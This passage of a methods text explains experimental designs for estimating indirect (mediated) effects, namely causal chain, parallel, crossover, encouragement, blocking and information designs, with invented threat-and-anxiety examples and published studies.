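The work from 2025 and 2026 strengthens the case for reporting a range beside the estimate and for using a sensitivity analysis that does not rely entirely on linear equations. None of it removes the need for an assumption about the mediator.

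The report should state which indirect effect the analyst estimated, which traits she adjusted for, when she measured them and why she chose them. It should name the most plausible unmeasured confounders and the direction in which each would push the estimate. It should give the strength of confounding at which the confidence interval first includes zero, next to the strength of confounding by the measured traits. If the mediator and outcome are binary, the bounds take a few lines of arithmetic and belong in the main text.

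For the invented experiment, the result could read as follows:

The severe threat raised the proportion of women choosing company by 30 percentage points. If no unmeasured trait affected both anxiety and this choice, anxiety accounted for an estimated 17.5 of those points. But a trait that raised the choice of company by 50 points could explain the entire estimate if its prevalence among equally anxious women differed by 35 points between the two groups. Assuming only random assignment, the indirect effect could be anywhere from −40 to 60 points, so the experiment does not establish that anxiety contributed.

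## Setting the mediator by experiment

The range from −40 to 60 points is so wide because the experimenter assigned the threats but not the anxiety. If she could also set anxiety, for example by randomly giving some women a calming drug and others a stimulant, loneliness could no longer create a false link between anxiety and the wish for company.

The experimenter would still not automatically obtain the indirect effect. That effect depends on what each woman would do at the level of anxiety she would have had under the other threat, and the experimenter does not know that level when choosing the drug. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, conclude that randomizing both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify a mechanism. Each of the three designs below therefore needs at least one further assumption.

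### The causal chain

In *Establishing a causal chain*, Spencer, Zanna and Fong recommend two separate experiments. In the first, the researcher randomizes T and measures M. In the second, she recruits new participants, randomizes M and measures Y. If T changes M and M changes Y, she concludes that T affects Y through M.

Their main example is a pair of experiments that Word, Zanna and Cooper published in 1974. The hypothesis was that interviewers' stereotypes make Black applicants perform worse by changing how the interviewers behave. In the first experiment, White participants interviewed a Black or a White confederate and behaved more distantly towards the Black one. *Part 5*, a teaching page on causal chain designs, lists less eye contact, more errors and shorter interviews. In the second experiment, White confederates interviewed White participants, treating them the way the first interviewers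 had treated either the Black or the White confederate. Participants who were treated more distantly did worse in the interview.

The second experiment tests the link that ordinary mediation analysis leaves open to confounding. If the researchers had only correlated interviewers' coldness with applicants' performance, they could not have ruled out that poor answers made the interviewers cold. In this experiment, the interviewers were confederates following a script, so the applicants' answers could not have caused their coldness.

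Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this design does not easily show how much of the effect passes through the mediator, but they reply that experimenters usually care more about establishing a cause than about how much variance it explains. They also acknowledge that the researcher must measure the same state in one experiment that she manipulates in the other. *Part 5* simulates a failure of this condition. In the first study, an eco-label makes a product seem more sustainable. In the second, a text meant to do the same mainly makes the product seem purer. Both links are statistically significant (0.72 and 0.37), although the two studies changed different perceptions.

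A researcher can check for this problem by giving participants in the second experiment the rating scale from the first. The manipulation should change the scores by about as much as the treatment did, and should not change ratings of related states. If the threat adds half a point of anxiety and the stimulant adds three, the second experiment measures the effect of a much larger change in anxiety than the threat produced.

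### Why two positive links can hide a negative effect

The causal chain has a gap even when both experiments are perfect. Suppose that a severe threat raises anxiety by one point in 40 percent of women and leaves it unchanged in the other 60 percent. Each point of anxiety lowers the wish for company by one point in the first group but would raise it by one point in the second.

| Share of women | Effect of threat on anxiety | Effect of one point of anxiety on wish for company | Indirect effect |
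|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The first experiment correctly shows that the threat raises average anxiety by 0.4. The second correctly shows that an extra point of anxiety raises the average wish for company by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). The average indirect effect is nevertheless −0.4, because the only women whom the threat makes anxious want company less as a result. A researcher relying on the two experiments would wrongly infer that the threat makes women seek company by making them anxious.

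Wunsch and Strobl (2018), in *Identification of Causal Mechanisms Based on Between-Subject Double Randomization Designs*, explain the general problem. The indirect effect comes entirely from people whose mediator responds to the treatment. Everyone else contributes nothing to it, even if a change in the mediator would affect them strongly. But the second experiment averages the mediator's effect over everyone, and the researcher cannot pick out the responders.

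When each person's outcome changes in proportion to the mediator, and at the same rate under both treatments, the error has a simple form:

Average indirect effect = (average effect of T on M × average effect of M on Y) + covariance of the two effects across people

In the table, the product is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the covariance is −0.48. Neither experiment reveals the covariance. If anxiety affected every woman equally, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the two averages would be correct.

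People respond to treatments in different ways. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide for researchers who run experiments on politics, gives the hypothetical example of a postcard that informs voters about corruption in their district. A voter who thought corruption was too severe to solve learns that it is milder than she expected, but the same postcard can convince a voter who thought it was manageable that it is worse than she expected.

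The sign reversal in the table still requires fairly unusual circumstances. If the threat calms nobody and anxiety never makes anyone want less company, the indirect effect cannot be negative. It could still be zero, as in the earlier example where the threat frightened only people whose anxiety did not affect their choices. A researcher who uses a causal chain should say why she thinks each effect runs in the same direction for nearly everyone.

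She can also measure traits that might change the mediator's effect. If a question about shyness, asked before the experiments, separated the 40 percent from the 60 percent, she could multiply the two links within each group and then average the results, which gives 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.4. Wunsch and Strobl prove that this approach works if the mediator has the same average effect on responders as on other people with the same measured traits. The approach can work even with some unmeasured confounders. Loneliness, for example, may raise both anxiety and the wish for company, as long as it does not change how strongly anxiety affects that wish.

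### The parallel design

Imai and colleagues propose running two experiments side by side in one population. The steps are:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, randomize only the treatment and let the mediator take its natural value. Measure the outcome.
3. In the second half, randomize the treatment and set the mediator at random too. Measure the outcome.
4. Estimate the total effect from the first half and the direct effect from the second half, and subtract.

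The estimator is:

Indirect effect = (mean Y at T = 1 − mean Y at T = 0, in the first half) − average over m of (mean Y at T = 1 and M = m − mean Y at T = 0 and M = m, in the second half)

The second part is the average controlled direct effect.

Suppose the first half reproduces the invented experiment in which the severe threat raised the share of women choosing company from 0.30 to 0.60. In the second half, the experimenter sets anxiety with a drug and finds these shares:

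| | Drug makes them calm | Drug makes them anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Severe threat | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The severe threat adds 0.10 whether the women are calm or anxious, so the direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The experimenter did not have to assume that women who became anxious naturally were otherwise like those who stayed calm.

She did have to assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. For every individual and every pair of mediator values m and m′:

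Y(1, m) − Y(1, m′) = Y(0, m) − Y(0, m′)

This means a given change in anxiety has the same effect on a woman whichever threat she hears. The threat's direct effect on her is then the same at every level of anxiety, so the experimenter can measure it with anxiety set at a chosen level and subtract it from the total effect measured with anxiety at its natural levels.

The condition must hold for each person, not just on average. Imai and colleagues show this with a population of two equally common types. In terms of the threat experiment, type A is anxious after the severe threat and calm after the mild one, while type B reacts the opposite way. The table shows who chooses company (1) and who waits alone (0).

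| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after severe threat, M(1) | Anxious | Calm |
| Anxiety after mild threat, M(0) | Calm | Anxious |
| Severe threat, anxious | 1 | 0 |
| Severe threat, calm | 0 | 1 |
| Mild threat, anxious | 0 | 1 |
| Mild threat, calm | 1 | 0 |

Both types choose company when their anxiety is at its natural level for the threat they heard, and wait alone when something has altered it. In the first half of the study, everyone chooses company, so the total effect is 0. In the second half, one type in each cell chooses company and the other waits alone, so every cell averages 0.5 and the estimated direct effect is 0. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.

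The true indirect effect under the severe threat is 1 for everyone. If a type A woman heard the severe threat but was as calm as she would have been under the mild threat, she would switch from company to waiting alone. A type B woman would also switch if she heard the severe threat but was as anxious as she would have been under the mild threat. The direct effect, with anxiety held at its level under the mild threat, is −1 and cancels the indirect effect.

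A second population would produce the same data. Half the women in it are always anxious and want company only when anxious. The other half are always calm and want company only when calm. The threat changes nobody's anxiety, so the indirect effect really is 0.

### Checking for interaction

A researcher can test whether the no-interaction condition holds on average by comparing the direct effects at different mediator values in the second half. In the drug example both are 0.10, which is consistent with the condition. But the direct effects are also equal in the two-type population, so the test can disprove the condition but not confirm it. Imai and colleagues suggest first measuring traits likely to affect the interaction, then running the design separately within groups that share those traits.

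The answer can also depend on the outcome's scale, as Theis Lange pointed out in the printed discussion of their paper. Suppose anxiety raises a woman's wish for company from 2 to 4 after a mild threat and from 4 to 8 after a severe one. In points, the effect of anxiety is twice as large after the severe threat, but on a logarithmic scale the two effects are equal because anxiety doubles the wish both times. A theory that anxiety makes people seek company rarely specifies which scale is right.

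Imai and colleagues illustrate the design and a likely violation with an experiment by Knoch and colleagues on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people reject unfair offers even though accepting would earn them money. A brain-imaging study had found that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was active while people decided whether to accept such offers. Knoch and colleagues disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, reasoning that if people then accepted more unfair offers, the region must normally restrain selfishness rather than the urge to punish unfairness.

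In a parallel design, T would be a fair or unfair offer, M the region's activity, and Y whether the player rejects the offer. Half the players would respond to offers without stimulation, and the experimenter would set the region's activity in the other half. But Knoch and colleagues found that disrupting the region affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, so the treatment and the mediator seem to interact.

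For example, suppose players accept every fair offer, and reject 60 percent of unfair offers when the region is active and 40 percent when pulses suppress it. Suppose also that, without pulses, the region is equally active for fair and unfair offers. The total effect of unfairness on rejection is 0.60. The direct effect is 0.60 with the region active and 0.40 with it suppressed, an average of 0.50. Subtracting this average from the total effect gives an indirect effect of 0.10, but the true indirect effect is zero because the offer's fairness does not change the region's activity.

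In a laboratory experiment in Kenya, Wunsch and Strobl could check such assumptions against direct evidence. Participants had either a safe or a risky project and could transfer money to a partner who had suffered a loss. The treatment was whether participants chose their project or received one at random, and the mediator was the project's risk. All participants stated which project they preferred, which identified the people in the random group who happened to receive the project they would have chosen. Their transfers show what people do when the project is assigned at random but the mediator has the value it would have had under free choice.

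The effect of the treatment differed strongly between safe and risky projects, so the no-interaction condition did not hold. The data were also inconsistent with the assumption that risk affected everyone's transfers equally. When Wunsch and Strobl let the effect vary with measured traits, their estimate matched the one from their direct method. This is good evidence for collecting such traits, although it comes from one experiment in which they had also measured the relevant confounders. Their direct method applies only when the treatment is the freedom to choose the mediator, so Schachter could not have used it.

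Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect, though that range sometimes excludes zero. The design also needs many participants. If the outcome varies equally in every cell, the standard error of the indirect effect is twice that of the total effect in an ordinary experiment with the same total sample size. As with the four-group design, detecting an indirect effect half the size of the total effect therefore takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the total effect in an ordinary experiment.

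### The crossover design

The experimenter does not need the no-interaction condition if she can observe each participant twice. In the first period, she randomizes the treatment and measures the mediator and the outcome. In the second period, she gives each participant the other treatment, holds the mediator at its first-period value, and measures the outcome again.

A woman who hears the mild threat first shows her natural anxiety under it, M(0). If the experimenter then gives her the severe threat and holds her anxiety at that level, her choice is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome that an ordinary experiment never reveals. A woman who hears the severe threat first will similarly reveal Y(0, M(1)). The two indirect effects are:

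At T = 1: mean first-period Y of those treated first − mean second-period Y of those treated second

At T = 0: mean second-period Y of those treated first − mean first-period Y of those treated second

Suppose that all participants resemble the first imaginary woman, whose anxiety was 2 under the mild threat and 4 under the severe one. Women who first hear the mild threat rate their wish for company at 3, then at 5 when they hear the severe threat with anxiety held at 2. Women who first hear the severe threat rate it at 8, then at 4 when they hear the mild threat with anxiety held at 4. The indirect effect is 8 − 5 = 3 under the severe threat and 4 − 3 = 1 under the mild one. These are the true values, even though threat and anxiety interact. In the two-type population, the same method correctly gives an indirect effect of 1 under the severe threat.

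This result assumes that there is no carry-over, meaning that the first treatment does not affect the average outcome in the second period, and that the passage of time does not affect it either. Schachter's procedure would almost certainly violate these assumptions, because women who had just prepared for painful shocks would probably react to the promise of a mild tingle with relief or disbelief, not as they would if they were hearing about the experiment for the first time.

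The experimenter can partly test for carry-over by leaving the mediator alone for some participants in the second period. In the example, women who hear the severe threat and then the mild one, without control of their anxiety, should average 3, like women who heard the mild threat first. An average of 4.5 would reveal carry-over. In the printed discussion, Nicholas Longford objects that failing to find carry-over does not establish that there is none. An average close to 3 is especially weak evidence in a small study. The experimenter should report how large a carry-over effect the data allow and compare it with the indirect effect.

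Carry-over is easier to avoid when the experimenter changes a document instead of a person. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with typically white or typically African American names, and the résumés with white names received more invitations to interview. The researchers also set the qualifications on each résumé, so they estimated a controlled direct effect of race at those qualifications. The racial gap was larger for better-qualified applicants, so the estimated effect depends on which qualifications the researchers chose.

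Imai and colleagues suggest taking the real résumés of African American applicants and sending each one out twice, once unchanged and once with a white-sounding name. Responses to the renamed résumés show how employers would respond to white applicants with the same qualifications, Y(1, M(0)). The difference between these and the responses to the unchanged résumés is the direct effect of race among these applicants, the part that does not depend on their qualifications.

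An employer who received both versions might notice, or compare the second with the first. The researcher can instead send the two versions at the same time to different employers, matched at random. This works because the crossover design needs its assumptions to hold only on average, and random matching makes the two groups of employers alike on average. With a language model, the researcher can similarly keep the first version from affecting the response to the second by starting every run afresh.

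The résumé study does not estimate the indirect effect of race through qualifications. To estimate it, the researcher would also need to know what qualifications each applicant would have had if she had been white, and changing résumés cannot reveal this.

### The consistency assumption

All three designs rely on the consistency assumption, that a mediator value set by the experimenter has the same effect as that value arising naturally. In the parallel design it takes this form for every person:

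If M(t) = m, then Y(t, M(t)) when the mediator arises naturally = Y(t, m) when the experimenter sets it

Researchers who use a drug to set anxiety must assume that a woman calmed by the drug behaves as she would if she were equally calm because the threat did not frighten her. If she notices the drug, she may wonder why the experimenter wants her calm, or decide that the shocks must be terrible. Either thought could change her choice even if the drug had the intended effect on her anxiety, and a manipulation check would not reveal this.

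In the printed discussion, David Draper gives the example of a hypothetical trial outside the laboratory in which the treatment is talk therapy, the mediator is whether a man takes a male contraceptive pill, and the outcome is his number of sexual partners. Draper thinks it foolhardy to assume that a man who chooses the pill will behave like a man whom researchers assign to take it. Wunsch and Strobl describe a similar problem with training for unemployed people. Someone who learns that a lottery has excluded her may lose heart, while someone whose caseworker has persuaded her of the programme's value may try harder.

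Donald Rubin adds that Y(t, m) may not have a single value if it depends on how the experimenter produces m. A sedative, a breathing exercise and a reassuring remark could all reduce a woman's anxiety from 4 to 2, but only the remark might also make the investigator seem kind. Fabrizia Mealli points out that some people may be unable to reach the required mediator value. If a woman could never be as calm before a painful shock as before a tickle, the indirect effect for her describes something that no experiment could produce.

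How a noticeable manipulation distorts the estimates depends on the design. Suppose the drug itself adds 0.10 to the share of women choosing company in every cell of the parallel design. The 0.10 cancels when the researcher subtracts one cell from another, so the estimate does not change. If the drug adds 0.10 only after the severe threat, the apparent direct effect rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the estimated indirect effect falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

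The crossover design is more vulnerable because the researcher compares outcomes with and without the manipulation. If holding anxiety constant adds one point to the wish for company in the example above, the estimates of the two indirect effects are 8 − 6 = 2 and 5 − 3 = 2. The true values are 3 and 1, so the estimates hide the interaction.

In Knoch and colleagues' experiment, every participant wore the same stimulation device and none knew whether it was active. An experimenter using a drug can likewise give everyone a pill, with a placebo for those whose anxiety she does not intend to change. Participants can still guess from side effects, so she should ask them at the end which pill they think they took.

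The parallel design also lets researchers compare women who became anxious naturally with women whom the drug made anxious. In the invented experiment, 83 percent of the naturally anxious women chose company after the severe threat, against 60 percent of the drugged women who became anxious. If the consistency assumption holds, this gap means that the naturally anxious women differed in other ways and that the earlier regression-style estimate was confounded. If the assumption fails, the drug may have caused the gap. The comparison alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

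### Choosing among the three

The crossover design is the best choice when the experimenter can apply both treatments to the same unit, or to exact copies of it, without the first affecting the second. This is often possible with résumés, written cases and software, but seldom with people who have just been frightened or deceived. The design also requires reproducing each unit's own mediator value, which is easy when the mediator is a list of qualifications but hard when it is an emotion.

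If the experimenter can set the mediator discreetly but each person can take part only once, she should use the parallel design. Before starting, she should choose the outcome scale and measure traits that might change the mediator's effect. If the direct effect differs between mediator values, she should report the direct effect at each value and a range for the indirect effect, because subtracting the direct effect from the total effect no longer gives a single figure with a clear meaning.

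The causal chain suits a researcher who has to manipulate the treatment and the mediator in separate studies, or who wants to establish both links before paying for a larger experiment. She can claim that the treatment changes the state and that changing the state changes the outcome. To claim more than that, she needs reasons to think the mediator affects people who respond to the treatment in much the same way as it affects everyone else. Using the same population and the same measures of background traits in both studies makes that assumption easier to defend.

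In the printed discussion, John Bullock and Donald Green recommend that social scientists estimate only these separate effects for now, because they doubt that any experiment can estimate indirect effects convincingly. Imai and colleagues reply that the parallel design contains the ordinary experiment, so a researcher who uses it loses only statistical power. Bullock and Green's caution seems right for emotions and beliefs, which experimenters can rarely set to an exact value without people noticing. It is less persuasive for a résumé, where the researcher can hold every qualification constant and change only the name.

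## Shifting, blocking or informing the mediator when it cannot be set

An experimenter can put any qualification on a résumé, but no drug or speech will bring every woman's anxiety to exactly 3 on a five-point scale. She can usually make some people more or less anxious, or tell them something that changes what they believe. Participants are less likely to notice a mild intervention, which makes the consistency assumption more plausible. However, the experimenter learns about fewer people, or gets a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate.

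### Encouraging a change in the mediator

Imai and colleagues adapt the parallel design to allow for a nudge that works on only some participants. The steps are:

1. Split the participants at random into two groups.
2. In one group, randomize only the treatment.
3. In the other group, randomize the treatment and then, also at random, encourage each person towards a higher or a lower value of the mediator.
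4. Measure the mediator and the outcome in everyone.

One suggestion for the immigration experiment by Brader and colleagues is a commonly used writing task in which people describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion.

Suppose the experimenter adds two such tasks to the invented experiment in which 60 percent of women were anxious after the severe threat and 60 percent chose company. One task is meant to calm the women and the other to alarm them.

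| Task after the severe threat | Share anxious | Share choosing company |
|---|---|---|
| Calming | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alarming | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If neither task has the opposite of its intended effect on anyone, 40 of every 100 women would be anxious after either task and 20 would be calm after either. The other 40, whom statisticians call compliers, would be calm after the calming task and anxious after the alarming one. The experimenter learns the effect of anxiety only for the compliers, because the tasks don't change whether the other women are anxious.

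The alarming task produces 20 more choices of company per 100 women than the calming task. If the tasks affect choices only through anxiety, all 20 come from the 40 compliers, so anxiety raises a complier's chance of choosing company by 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 on average. This is an instrumental variable estimate, with the randomized task as the instrument. Loneliness cannot distort it, because lonely women were as likely to get one task as the other.

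The 0.5 is the effect of anxiety on compliers who have heard the severe threat. Their indirect effect also depends on whether the threat made them anxious. Without any task, 20 of the 40 compliers are anxious after the severe threat. If the severe threat calms nobody and all 20 would have been calm after the mild one, the average indirect effect among the compliers is 20 × 0.5/40 = 0.25. If it calms nobody but all 20 would have been anxious after either threat, the average is zero. The experimenter cannot tell which is true, so this design yields a range for the indirect effect. The range is wider if anxiety may affect some of these women more than others.

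### What the nudge must not do

The nudge must affect the outcome only through the mediator. Imai and colleagues note that a participant may take the writing task as a hint that the experiment is about the bad side of immigration, and her opinion may then change for a reason unrelated to her anxiety. They suggest not mentioning immigration or ethnicity in the instructions.

A small violation biases the estimate more when the nudge is weak. Suppose that writing about a frightening event also reminds some women of being alone, which directly adds 4 percentage points to the share choosing company. If the tasks change the anxiety of 40 women in 100, this inflates the estimated effect of anxiety by 0.04/0.40 = 0.10. If gentler tasks change the anxiety of only 10 women in 100, the same 4 points inflate it by 0.40. Gentler tasks are less likely to have side effects, but they are not necessarily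 safer overall.

The nudge must also not move anyone in the wrong direction. Imai and colleagues consider this a serious concern for writing tasks, because putting an emotion into words can relieve it. Suppose an alarming task makes 30 women in 100 anxious and calms 10 others who would have been anxious without it. Anxiety raises the chance of choosing company by 20 percentage points among the 30 and by 80 among the 10. The task then adds 6 choices of company and removes 8, while the number of anxious women rises by 20. The estimated effect of anxiety is −2/20 = −0.1, although anxiety makes all 40 women more likely to want company.

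In the printed discussion of the paper, Carlo Berzuini doubts that compliers are a stable group. Someone who reacts to a task with anxiety today may not react to it next week, and the estimate would then describe only the people who happened to react that day. He is more comfortable with an experiment on mice in which a gene acts as the nudge. The researchers induce a disease resembling multiple sclerosis at one of two severities, and a gene variant raises the expression of an ion channel that may mediate the damage. Molecular knowledge gives some reason to expect the variant to work the same way in most mice, but we have no comparable knowledge about writing tasks.

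Fabrizia Mealli prefers to compare the treatment's total effect in people whose mediator it changes with its total effect in people whose mediator it doesn't change. In the second group the whole effect must be direct, so a large effect there means the treatment works by a route other than the mediator. This comparison avoids outcomes that no one can observe, such as Y(1, M(0)) for a woman whom the threat makes anxious. But the experimenter cannot tell who is in which group, and Mealli acknowledges that the effects may differ only because the groups contain different kinds of people.

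### Encouraging people to stay as they were

The crossover design also has a version that uses encouragement instead of setting the mediator. In the second period, the experimenter nudges a random half of the participants to keep their first-period mediator value.

Suppose women hear the mild threat first and the severe threat second. Without a nudge, 70 percent have the same level of anxiety both times, and 60 percent choose company in the second period. With the nudge, 90 percent have the same level and 52 percent choose company. The nudge therefore worked on 20 women in 100, whom Imai and colleagues call pliable. In the second period, each of them shows Y(1, M(0)) with the nudge and would have shown Y(1, M(1)) without it. The difference between these outcomes is the indirect effect, so its average among the pliable women is (0.60 − 0.52)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.40.

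This design gives a single estimate where the parallel version gives a range, but like the original crossover design, it assumes no carry-over. Hainmueller and Hiscox asked low-income Americans about either highly skilled or low-skilled immigrants, asked about the other group two weeks later, and found little carry-over. Imai and colleagues propose adding a question about future access to public services, then using a news story about state budgets in the second period to push each person's expectations back to their earlier level. The story could change opinions of immigration other than through these expectations.

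### Why the original treatment is a poor instrument

A researcher with no writing task may be tempted to use the treatment itself as the instrument. She divides its effect on the outcome by its effect on the check response:

Estimated effect of M on Y = c/a

In the invented experiment, the severe threat raises both the share of anxious women and the share choosing company by 0.30, so the estimate, which is the ratio of the two increases, is 1, compared with 0.5 from the tasks.

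The calculation assumes that the threat has no direct effect, but whether it has one is the question the researcher set out to study. Multiplying the estimate by the threat's effect on anxiety gives a × (c/a) = c, which is the total effect. The result will therefore be complete mediation in every data set. For the lonely women in the earlier case, the estimate is 0.5/1 = 0.5 per point of anxiety, although anxiety had no effect on them. Encouragement does not require the assumption of no direct effect, because the experimenter compares people who received the same treatment.

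Using the treatment as an instrument makes sense when it could hardly affect the outcome except through the mediator. If doctors randomly prescribe a drug or an identical placebo, the prescription probably affects health only through the drug that patients take. A threat of electric shocks doesn't meet this condition, because it also arouses curiosity and distrust, which could affect the outcome.

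The design of a trial can sometimes provide a better instrument. *Designing trials of complex interventions for efficacy and mechanisms evaluation*, a paper on mental health research, proposes four such designs. In one, "parallel trials", researchers test different interventions at the same time using the same measures. In another, "mediated moderation", they measure a potential instrument before treatment, such as a trait that predicts how strongly the treatment will change the mediator.

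An invented example shows how a trait can help. Suppose half the women have had a bad electric shock before. Among them, the severe threat raises the share who are anxious by 0.50 and the share choosing company by 0.40. Among the rest, it raises these shares by 0.10 and 0.20. In the first group, the threat's effect is 0.40 larger on anxiety and 0.20 larger on choosing company, so the estimated effect of anxiety is again 0.5, and the direct effect is 0.15 in both groups. The calculation assumes that the direct effect and the effect of anxiety are the same in the two groups. It fails if women with a bad memory of shocks also want more advice from the people they wait with.

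### A simulated test of the designs

Brader and colleagues did not manipulate anyone's anxiety, so Imai and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much encouragement might have added. They treated anxiety and opposition to immigration as yes-or-no variables. Among the 68 people who read a negative story about a Latino man, 60.3% were anxious and 82.4% opposed immigration. Among the 198 people in the other conditions, 32.8% were anxious and 64.1% opposed immigration.

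They then randomly generated a population that could have produced these data. Because they had created it, they knew its true indirect effects and could compare them with the limits each design would give without the no-interaction assumption.

| Design and group | Indirect effect under treatment | Indirect effect under control |
|---|---|---|
| True value, everyone | 0.301 | −0.045 |
| Single experiment | −0.175 to 0.825 | −0.642 to 0.359 |
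| Parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 | −0.362 to 0.358 |
| Encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 | −0.403 to 0.359 |
| True value, compliers | 0.392 | 0.014 |
| Encouragement, compliers | 0.089 to 0.686 | −0.212 to 0.183 |

An experimenter who could only nudge people's anxiety would learn nearly as much about the indirect effect under treatment as one who could set it. Either could conclude that the effect is positive, which a single experiment never allows, but neither could tell whether it is tiny or larger than the total effect. No design establishes the sign of the indirect effect under control, which is unsurprising because its true value is so close to zero.

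The value of 0.301 is a property of the invented population, not an estimate of anxiety's effect on real readers. The total effect in the data was 0.182, so in this population the story would have reduced opposition by about 0.12 if it had not changed anxiety, which is possible but odd. The simulated nudge was very effective, since 73 percent of people in the treatment condition and 39 percent in the control condition were compliers. A weaker writing task would bring the limits for the whole population closer to those of the single experiment. These limits also assume a very large sample, and real data from 68 treated people would add a good deal of uncertainty.

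### Blocking and enhancing

Some experimenters try to change how strongly the mediator responds to the treatment instead of estimating the indirect effect. Pirlott and MacKinnon described such designs in 2016. In a blocking design, the experimenter crosses the treatment with a manipulation that keeps the mediator from responding to it. If the treatment works through the mediator, its effect should shrink or vanish. In an enhancing design, the experimenter strengthens the mediator's response and expects a larger effect. *Establishing a causal chain* recommends such designs for processes that are easy to manipulate but hard to measure, because they do not require a rating from each participant.

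*Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* describes how researchers who think that a therapy reduces anxiety by changing dysfunctional thoughts could randomly block that change in some patients. If the benefit disappeared, they would have evidence for the mechanism, but blocking the change is often unethical or impractical.

In the following invented results, the blocking manipulation is a remark that a doctor will sit with each woman throughout.

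| | No remark | Doctor will be present |
|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Severe threat | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The threat raises the wish for company by 2 points without the remark and by 0.5 with it. The experimenter randomized both factors, so the remark did reduce the threat's effect, but it is less clear whether it did so by preventing anxiety. A woman who is curious about the shocks can question the doctor instead of the other participants, which would produce the same results even if anxiety played no part.

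Social Science Space (2015) notes that experimenters may measure the factor that dampens or strengthens the process instead of manipulating it. For example, they might compare people who are calm by temperament with people who are not. This comparison gives weaker evidence than manipulation, because calm people differ from nervous ones in other ways that could change how they respond to a threat.

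Blocking the mediator at two levels is more informative than blocking it at one. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* tests whether people who feel worse off than others put less effort into improving themselves because they see little chance of rising economically. One study assigned people to high or low deprivation and to one of three conditions, which fixed the perceived chance of rising at a high level, fixed it at a low level, or left it free. The researchers predicted that deprivation would reduce self-improvement when perceptions were free, but much less when they were fixed at either level.

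If the effect vanished at only one of the fixed levels, the simplest explanation would be an interaction. For example, deprivation might matter only when people see little chance of rising. If the effect vanished at both levels, that would be better evidence that it passes through the perception. The inference could still fail if deprivation had opposite direct effects on different people that happened to cancel when the experimenter fixed the perception, but this would be quite a coincidence.

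### Supplying or withholding information

When the mediator is a belief, the experimenter can often block it by telling participants the relevant fact. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) analysed this approach, using a design that randomizes the treatment and, separately, whether participants receive information about the mediator or have to infer it.

One of their examples is an experiment in which Maya Sen asked people to judge invented US Supreme Court nominees. A respondent who learns only that a nominee is black may guess that the nominee is a Democrat and support or oppose the nominee for that reason. Of 1,650 respondents, 764 saw profiles without the nominee's party and 886 saw profiles with it. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Sen found that people relied heavily on party when they knew it and appeared to use signals such as race when they did not.

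The comparison of interest is the eliminated effect, the part of the total effect that disappears when everyone has the same information:

Eliminated effect = total effect − controlled direct effect at m

A little algebra shows what it contains. The total effect is the indirect effect under treatment plus the direct effect with the mediator at its untreated value, M(0). Therefore:

Eliminated effect = indirect effect + [direct effect at M(0) − controlled direct effect at m]

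The bracket is nonzero if the treatment's direct effect differs between the mediator value people would have assumed without the treatment and the value the experimenter supplies. It measures an interaction, and it can be large even when nothing passes through the mediator. The two imaginary participants from the discussion of potential outcomes illustrate this. The severe threat raised one's anxiety from 2 to 4 and left the other's at 2.

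| Participant | Anxiety fixed at | Total effect | Controlled direct effect | Eliminated effect | Indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety rises | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Anxiety rises | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Anxiety stays at 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anxiety stays at 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An eliminated effect of 3 can therefore be entirely indirect or entirely an interaction. It equals the indirect effect if the treatment and the mediator do not interact for any individual, or if the supplied value is the one everyone would have assumed without the treatment. For example, if all respondents assumed a white nominee was a Republican, telling them that every nominee was a Republican would isolate the indirect effect of race through party.

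Among the 583 Democratic respondents, minority nominees received more support than white ones when the profile left out party. The eliminated effects were generally positive, most clearly for black nominees. Assumptions about party therefore help explain the effect of race, though the design cannot show how much of this comes from respondents inferring party from race.

A second example shows how much an eliminated effect can differ from an indirect effect. Tomz and Weeks had asked Americans whether they would support a preemptive strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. Support was lower when the country was a democracy, and in their mediation analysis they attributed part of the difference to democracies seeming less threatening. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen repeated the experiment in 2016 with 1,247 people and told half of them that the country wanted the weapons for a conflict with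 a neighbour.

Giving everyone the same information about the threat more than doubled democracy's negative effect on support. It should have weakened that effect if democracy reduced support partly by making the country seem less threatening and nothing else were going on. The effect was statistically significant only with the information. The eliminated effect, which is the effect without the information minus the effect with it, was therefore positive.

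Acharya, Blackwell and Sen offer two possible explanations. The first is that perceived threat does mediate the effect, but a stronger interaction runs in the opposite direction. Respondents who heard only that the country was an autocracy may have pictured something like North Korea, and the kind of government may matter less to people who already feel so threatened. The second is that an anxious temperament made people both see more threat and favour a strike, which would have biased the original mediation analysis.

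They conclude that threat is part of the mechanism, but they use "mechanism" for interactions as well as indirect effects. A conclusion in this broad sense is useful to someone who wants to know what would change an effect, but it does not support the claim that people opposed striking democracies because they found them less threatening.

### When a manipulation moves more than its target

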